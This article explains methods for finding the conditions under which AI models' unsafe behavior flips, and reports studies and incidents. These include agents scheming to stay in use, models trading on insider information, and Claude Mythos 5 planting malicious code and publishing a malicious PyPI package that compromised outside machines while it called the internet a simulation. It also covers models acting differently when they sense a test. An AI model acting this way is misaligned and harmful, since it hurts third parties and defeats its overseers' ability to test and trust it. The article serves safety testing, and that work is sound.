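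| Name of the firm | Violation rate | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| Phoenix Asset Management | 88.3% | +2.02 |
| WhiteStone Inc (original) | 77.3% | +1.23 |
| Granite Capital | 53.0% | +0.12 |
| Meridian Partners | 43.0% | −0.28 |

The four rates average 65%, but each is at least 12 points away from that average. Chance can't explain the 45-point gap between the highest and lowest rates. If the name made no difference, that gap would typically be about 6 points.

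The three models that never made the trade may be just as sensitive to names. Changing Meridian to Phoenix shifted Llama's log-odds by 2.3, but the same shift in a model that started at −9 would probably produce no violations in 300 runs.

Rewording the scenario had even larger effects than changing names. Across all the versions, three of the models each had a lowest rate of 0% and a highest rate between 70% and 88%. However, some of the rewordings also changed the facts. In one, the portfolio's loss grew from 7% to 8%, and the rumored merger became an acquisition due the next day. A stronger temptation could explain part of the variation. Changing names gives a cleaner comparison, though those results come from a single scenario.

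### When a published prompt stops being typical

The original wording produced more violations than the average altered version in all four models that made the trade. To find out why, the researchers wrote another 200 versions in four length groups, from much shorter than the original to much longer, and ran each 100 times on older and newer models.

Llama 2 broke the law more often as prompts grew longer, and its results on the original prompt fit that trend. Claude Haiku 3 broke the law most often on prompts about as long as the original, and less often on much shorter or longer ones. Llama 3.3 broke the law in more than 85% of runs on the original but in 1% of runs on the shorter versions. Qwen 3's violation rate rose from 0% on much shorter versions to about 30% on slightly shorter ones.

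The researchers suspect that the published scenario ended up in training data and that newer models imitate the misconduct it describes. The scenario included a canary string, a marker meant to keep a text out of training data, but nobody outside the companies knows whether developers excluded it. A more ordinary explanation could also be selection. A scenario becomes well known because it makes a model misbehave, and other wordings, which nobody selected for that, will tend to produce less misbehavior. To settle the question, someone would have to train two copies of a model, one with the published text and one without.

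Whichever explanation is right, a model's score on a well-known prompt can differ greatly from its scores on slight variations of that prompt. If a developer trains a model to pass the public version, the model could instead do better on that version than on the variations.

### A procedure for finding thresholds

A test designed to find flips could follow these steps.

1. Choose control variables that a user, an attacker or the surrounding software could really change.
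2. Vary them one at a time, then several together.
3. Locate the setting at which the behavior reaches 50%, and the settings for 10% and 90%.
4. Repeat every setting, and subtract the stochastic floor and the effect of harmless rewording.
5. Let the conversation continue, to see whether the change lasts.
6. Test again after fine-tuning or any other update.
7. Report the threshold, the width and the worst neighborhood beside the mean.

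A neighborhood is a group of similar variants, such as all the prompts of about the same length. Its rate is safer to report than that of the single worst prompt, which is probably inflated by luck. If 37 variants all had a true rate of 50%, the highest and lowest measured rates would still differ by about 12 percentage points after 300 runs each. Rerunning the worst variants with fresh samples removes most of this bias.

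### Choosing and combining the variables

When a safety test varies a condition in steps, each step should change the same kind of thing. One experiment asked eight models about places that don't exist, with system prompts that applied five levels of pressure to answer. At the second level, "Try to answer even if uncertain", 91% of replies declined to invent an answer. At the third, which forbade the model to say it didn't know, 65% declined. Two stronger levels, the last of which threatened shutdown, lowered the figure only to 54% and 52%. The sharp drop at the third level may not be due to pressure alone, because the instruction also changes there from encouragement to prohibition. These figures are also averages across models that differed widely. Claude Sonnet 4.6 stayed at 100% at the fourth level, while Qwen 2.5 72B fell from 100% to 14%, on a much smaller sample.

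Testing variables one at a time can miss a threshold even if they don't interact. Suppose a behavior has a probability of 1.8%, or −4 in log-odds, and a tight deadline and a false claim of authority each add 2 to the log-odds. Either alone raises the probability to 12%, and both together raise it to 50%. The number of tests needed to cover every combination grows quickly, reaching 1,024 for ten on-off variables. But six well-chosen combinations include every pair of settings at least once. These six tests expose flips that need two changes, though they may miss those that need three.

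*SchemeArena* (Ruan, Nair and colleagues, 2026) applied a factor-by-factor design to scheming, which means secretly pursuing a goal that conflicts with the assigned task. In each of 400 scenarios, an agent has an ordinary job, files and tools. The researchers varied four factors: a long-term goal such as staying in use, pressure such as the threat of replacement, hints about how to pursue the goal, and monitoring. They tested seven setups on five agents that are now old.

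With every factor off, the agents schemed in 22% to 32% of runs. Pressure alone added 2 to 8.5 percentage points. A long-term goal alone raised the rate to between 74% and 81%, and adding pressure as well raised it only slightly more. The table gives the rates for two of the agents in the setups with a goal or a hint.

| Setup | OpenAI's o1 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| Long-term goal only | 74.4% | 75.7% |
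| Light hint | 70.9% | 63.1% |
| Light hint, with the agent's actions monitored | 76.5% | 68.6% |
| Detailed hint | 98.0% | 68.7% |

Detailed hints had a large effect on o1 and a small one on Claude. The two agents were about 8 points apart with a light hint and 29 points apart with a detailed one, so a test that used only one hint level could have made them look similar or very different. Both agents schemed less with a light hint than with a goal alone, so more encouragement did not always increase scheming. Monitoring only the agents' actions slightly raised scheming rates.

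The absolute rates deserve little weight. Ruan and colleagues kept a scenario only if at least one of four models had already schemed in it. The agent's instructions also state the long-term goal, so an agent that pursues it may partly be following orders. Compared with human labels, the automated judge that decided which runs counted as scheming had an accuracy of 83.03%, a precision of 83.03% and no missed cases. All three figures can hold only if the judge labeled every run in the comparison as scheming. The comparison therefore gives no evidence that the judge can recognize an innocent run, and some of the 22% to 32% may be false alarms.

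The differences between setups are more informative, because the scenarios and the judge stayed the same. But the four factors have 36 possible combinations, and seven setups are too few to show how most of the factors interact.

### Searching for a threshold

Suppose a tester wants the smallest number of examples, from 1 to 128, at which a behavior becomes more likely than not. Bisection tests a setting in the middle of the range, discards the half that can't contain the threshold, and repeats. Since 2⁷ is 128, seven tests are enough. In the earlier worked example, whose threshold was 16 examples, the search could test 64, 32, 16, 8, 12, 14 and 15.

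Because outputs are sampled randomly, each setting needs repeated runs. If the true probability of a behavior is 60%, most of 20 runs will show the less likely behavior about 13% of the time, compared with 2% for 100 runs. With 100 runs per setting, the search takes 700 runs, while testing all 128 settings would take 12,800. Errors are most likely close to the threshold, where they move the estimate by only an example or two.

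Dangerous behavior is often a concern before it becomes 50% likely, but lower probabilities take more runs to measure. If 300 runs produce no flips, the true rate could still be almost 1%, because a 1% rate would give that result about one time in twenty. Ruling out a rate of one in 10,000 with the same confidence takes about 30,000 runs without a flip. For rarer behavior, a tester has to read the system's output probabilities directly or estimate the rate by extrapolation.

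Psychologists face a similar problem when they look for the faintest tone a person can hear. In a simple staircase test, the tone gets one step quieter after each "yes" and one step louder after each "no". The volume settles around the level the listener hears half the time. For a model, the tester would add an example after each safe answer and remove one after each unsafe answer.

Unequal steps find other points on the curve. If the tester adds one example after each safe answer and removes nine after each unsafe one, the staircase settles near the point where 10% of answers are unsafe, because the upward and downward moves balance there. This point is more useful for safety, and testing near it produces fewer unsafe answers.

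QUEST, which Watson and Pelli introduced in 1983, uses the results more efficiently. It assigns a probability to every possible threshold, updates these by Bayes' rule after each answer, and runs the next trial at the most likely value. A few dozen answers can be enough, but QUEST assumes that the tester already knows the curve's shape and width. Kontsevich and Tyler's 1999 method also estimates the width. These methods suit models better than people in one respect, since a model given a fresh prompt each time doesn't tire or learn from earlier trials.

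All these methods assume a monotone curve, one that never reverses direction, but Claude Haiku 3's curve had a peak. If both the shortest and the longest prompts look safe, a bisection search gives no reason to test the lengths between them. If one end is safe and the other unsafe, the curve must cross the threshold an odd number of times, but bisection finds only one crossing. A staircase can also settle around one crossing and estimate it precisely without revealing any others.

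A coarse grid reduces this risk. The tester first measures the system's behavior with 0, 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32, 64 and 128 examples, then searches inside each interval where the result changes. In the worked example, finding the 10%, 50% and 90% points this way takes nine further settings, for 1,800 runs in total. Running two staircases from opposite ends provides another check, because they will probably converge on different points if there are several crossings. Neither method reliably finds a peak narrower than the gaps in the grid.

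### Comparing rates instead of single runs

If a tester compares runs in pairs, the stochastic floor (how often two runs of the same version differ by chance) can hide a real effect. In the insider-trading scenario, one Phoenix run and one Meridian run would end differently 55% of the time. But two Meridian runs would differ 49% of the time and two Phoenix runs 21%, so the floor averages 35%. The excess over that floor is only about 20 points, although the violation rates are 45 points apart.

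If two versions of a prompt have rates p and q, the excess disagreement is (p − q)², so a 10-point difference in rates produces only one extra disagreement per hundred pairs. It is better to estimate each version's rate from many runs and compare the rates.

### Cues that a situation is a test

A model's behavior can also change when the wording of a test reveals that it is a test. In *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English*, Garg, Mitra and colleagues (2026) varied this cue in graded steps. They gave four open models 199 harmful and 200 harmless requests in English and five Indian languages, either with no cue or with one of four notes. The table shows the average change in refusals, in percentage points.

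| Note added to the prompt | Harmful requests | Harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| Responses are logged to improve the service | +2.5 | +0.4 |
| Responses are logged, and a safety team reviews them | +7.1 | +1.8 |
| A machine-style tag marks a safety evaluation | +9.0 | +3.0 |
| This is a formal, scored safety evaluation | +13.8 | +3.9 |

The average climbs steadily, with no sudden jump. But the models used greedy decoding, so the smooth average is made up of individual flips. The last two notes give the same information in different forms, so the scale partly measures style. Some groups had little room to change, because one model already refused more than 91% of harmful requests in Telugu and Kannada without any cue. The models had 24 to 72 billion parameters and did not reason before answering, which limits what the results imply for current systems.

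*Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* measured refusals, but other protective behavior follows a similar pattern. *Moral Safety in LLMs* (2026) reports that models give less protection to the person described in a prompt as the prompt looks less like a fairness test.

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (2026), Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, varied the opposite cue, evidence that a target is real. In July 2026, during one of the institute's hacking exercises, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 had tried to slip malicious code into a real programmer's project. The researchers took the summary the model had been working from and added 0 to 16 statements, in steps of two, suggesting or stating that the programmer was a real person with no part in the exercise. They ran the agent 25 times at each level, with simulated tools.

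With about four added statements, the model was more likely than not to say, when asked directly, that the attack would be harmful and out of scope. But when it carried on with the task without being asked, it continued the attack in every run, even with all 16 statements in place, so its behavior showed no threshold in the range tested. Continuing in 25 out of 25 runs is compatible with a true rate as low as 89%, but even at that rate the model would usually continue the attack. The number fell to 3 in 25 only when the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK".

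A test that relied on questions would therefore have found a threshold that was reassuring but measured the wrong thing. The same gap appeared in five other models, although in three of them it mostly disappeared when the researchers asked whether the programmer was real instead of whether the attack would cause harm. The count of attacks also included runs in which the model only prepared an attack.

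### Why awareness is hard to measure

A model's awareness of testing can bias results in either direction. The model may behave unusually well if it recognizes a safety test, or worse than it would elsewhere if it takes its surroundings for a harmless simulation or a puzzle. Google's Gemini has sometimes behaved worse for this reason.

Järviniemi and colleagues ran into both problems in a larger evaluation with 100 simulated scenarios. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outside target in 60% of runs, while three newer Anthropic models did so in 1% or fewer. But the newer models suspected much more often that their alignment was being tested, so the researchers could not say how much of the improvement was real. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra tried to deliver the code in 32% of runs, but in 89% it also correctly stated that its tool results were fabricated.

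One of the newer models, Claude Opus 5.5, made no attempt in 300 runs. If the runs were independent, the true rate could still be 1%. But they came from 100 scenarios with three runs each, so if the scenario largely decides the outcome, the true rate could be closer to 3%. GPT-5.5 also made no attempt, but this is weaker evidence of restraint because the model mostly cited practical obstacles when it stopped short of an attack, such as being unable to register an account. An easier route might have taken it past its threshold, so tests should also vary how difficult the bad action is.

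Reading a model's reasoning can't settle how aware it is that it is being tested. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) found that simple probes of six open models' internal activity could partly distinguish test prompts from real user prompts. The strength of this signal barely predicted whether a model would mention being tested. That relationship was hard to measure, though, because all the prompts in the comparison came from a single honesty test and at least 94% of outputs did not mention testing.

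Montoya, Haskins and Adams provide more direct evidence in *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*. They trained models to use a certain programming style more often in test-like settings, then removed every detected mention of testing from one model's reasoning. That model still used the style 7 percentage points more often in test-like settings. In a smaller model, the remaining gap was 65 points.

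### Discounting signs that a system is real

A model can also make the opposite mistake and treat a real system as a test. *An Alignment Assessment of Recent Cybersecurity Incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four incidents, separate from the one in the UK, in which Claude models got into outside systems during hacking exercises. The models had been told that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

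In the most serious case, Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public library from which programmers install Python software. Fifteen outside machines installed it, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database. Throughout, the model described the internet as a simulation in its reasoning. When Anthropic showed the same tool results one at a time to fresh copies of the model, the copies judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system. During the incident, only 1% of the model's steps included reasoning that clearly identified the system as real.

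The company then replayed the moment just before the model committed to its plan, with stronger signs that the target was real. The model acknowledged this possibility in 88% of runs, up from about 11%, a shift of 4 units of log-odds. But it still acted outside its sandbox in about 45% of runs. Only an explicit statement that the host was on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package by the original route, and even then it looked for a simulated way to upload it in 22% of runs.

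Claude Opus 4.7 responded to a different cue, which was whether it had permission. It had attacked a real company with nearly the same name as the fictional target, and it knew the company was real. Adding a record of the company's long history barely changed how often it interacted with the site (67%, compared with 69% without the record). A notice that access was not permitted cut the rate to 23%, mostly harmless reading, and a firmer note from the operator cut it to zero. A tester who had varied only the evidence that the company was real would have concluded that evidence hardly affects this model.

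Anthropic's tests before release had not revealed the danger. None had included a task that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and could not be solved within the rules. The company has since built a simulated version, in which Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs. Two newer models did so in 31% and 33% of runs. These rates are hard to apply to real use, because the program running the simulation tried to provoke bad behavior, and the models were right when they said their surroundings were fake.

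### Whether a correction lasts

A flip toward safe behavior may not last. Anthropic replayed Mythos 5 from points near its harmful actions, added a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope, and varied the number of steps between the reminder and the decision.

| Steps since the reminder | Runs in which the model stopped |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 1 | 55% |
| 2 | 45% |
| 3 | 40% |
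| No reminder | 0% |

A test that put the reminder just before the decision would have made it look very effective. More than half of that effect was gone three steps later, and the incident lasted nearly 1,900 steps. The table shows why a tester should let a run continue after a cue has worked. This fading is not strictly hysteresis, because the text was still growing and the model's own recent actions made up more and more of it.

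An update can also invalidate an earlier test result. After the software replaced Mythos 5's transcript with a summary for the second time, the share of answers acknowledging possible real-world effects jumped from near zero to about 40%. Testers should therefore treat a new summary as an update, like a new system prompt or a round of fine-tuning. Since models can be built to fail after a single training step, a developer that lets customers fine-tune its model should also test copies trained on data similar to what those customers would use.

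### Objections

These tests cost more than measuring a single average. For short answers, 1,800 runs per variable is affordable, but the exercises in Anthropic's incidents took 10 to 34 hours each. Testers can save money by starting from a stored transcript just before a decision and running only the next few steps, as both Anthropic and the UK institute did. But the transcript already contains the earlier misbehavior, which may encourage more of it. A sensible compromise is to use short replays to find the likely thresholds and full runs to confirm the worst ones.

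Testers have good reason to discard variants that would never occur in practice, such as nonsense prompts, when estimating ordinary use, but not when testing against attackers. For ordinary use, *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) describes running the tested model inside the software real users have, and replaying real sessions with a test request added at the end. Testers also shouldn't be too quick to reject a scenario because its task is impossible. Human reviewers of the SchemeArena scenarios rated the settings as highly plausible but gave lower ratings for whether the tasks could be solved. Yet in two of Anthropic's four incidents, the trouble began when the target machine stopped working and left the model with a task it couldn't finish.

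Developers may also train their models to pass the tests, so testers can keep some variants private, write new ones for each release and report the gap between public and private results. Training on a wide range of variants is fine if it makes the model safer on all of them, but it's a problem if the model learns to recognize the test. A private set written in the same style as the public one may not reveal that.

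Many boundaries are harmless, and some are what a developer wants. When one line about the public internet stopped Mythos 5 from uploading its package, the sudden flip was correct. The fault was that weaker evidence had not caused it earlier. A score that only counted flips would have penalized the model for stopping. Testers should therefore decide before each run which changes in evidence should change the model's decision, and in which direction. They can then also count a failure to flip as an error, such as the 25 attacks that continued after 16 clarifications.
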